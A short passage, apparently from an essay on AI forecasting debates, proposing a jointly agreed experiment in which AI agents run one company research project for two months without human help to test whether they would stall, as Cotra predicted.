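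Experiments that both sides agree on would give answers sooner than most bets. Cotra, for example, predicted that AI agents left to do all of a company's research would probably get stuck and bring progress to a halt within weeks. A company could test this on one project by giving the agents a fixed supply of computing power and no human help for two months. Kokotajlo and Erdil could each predict the result and say how it would change their forecasts, and an outside team could check that nobody helped the agents. Success on one project would not prove that AI could run a whole laboratory, and the company might want to keep the details secret.
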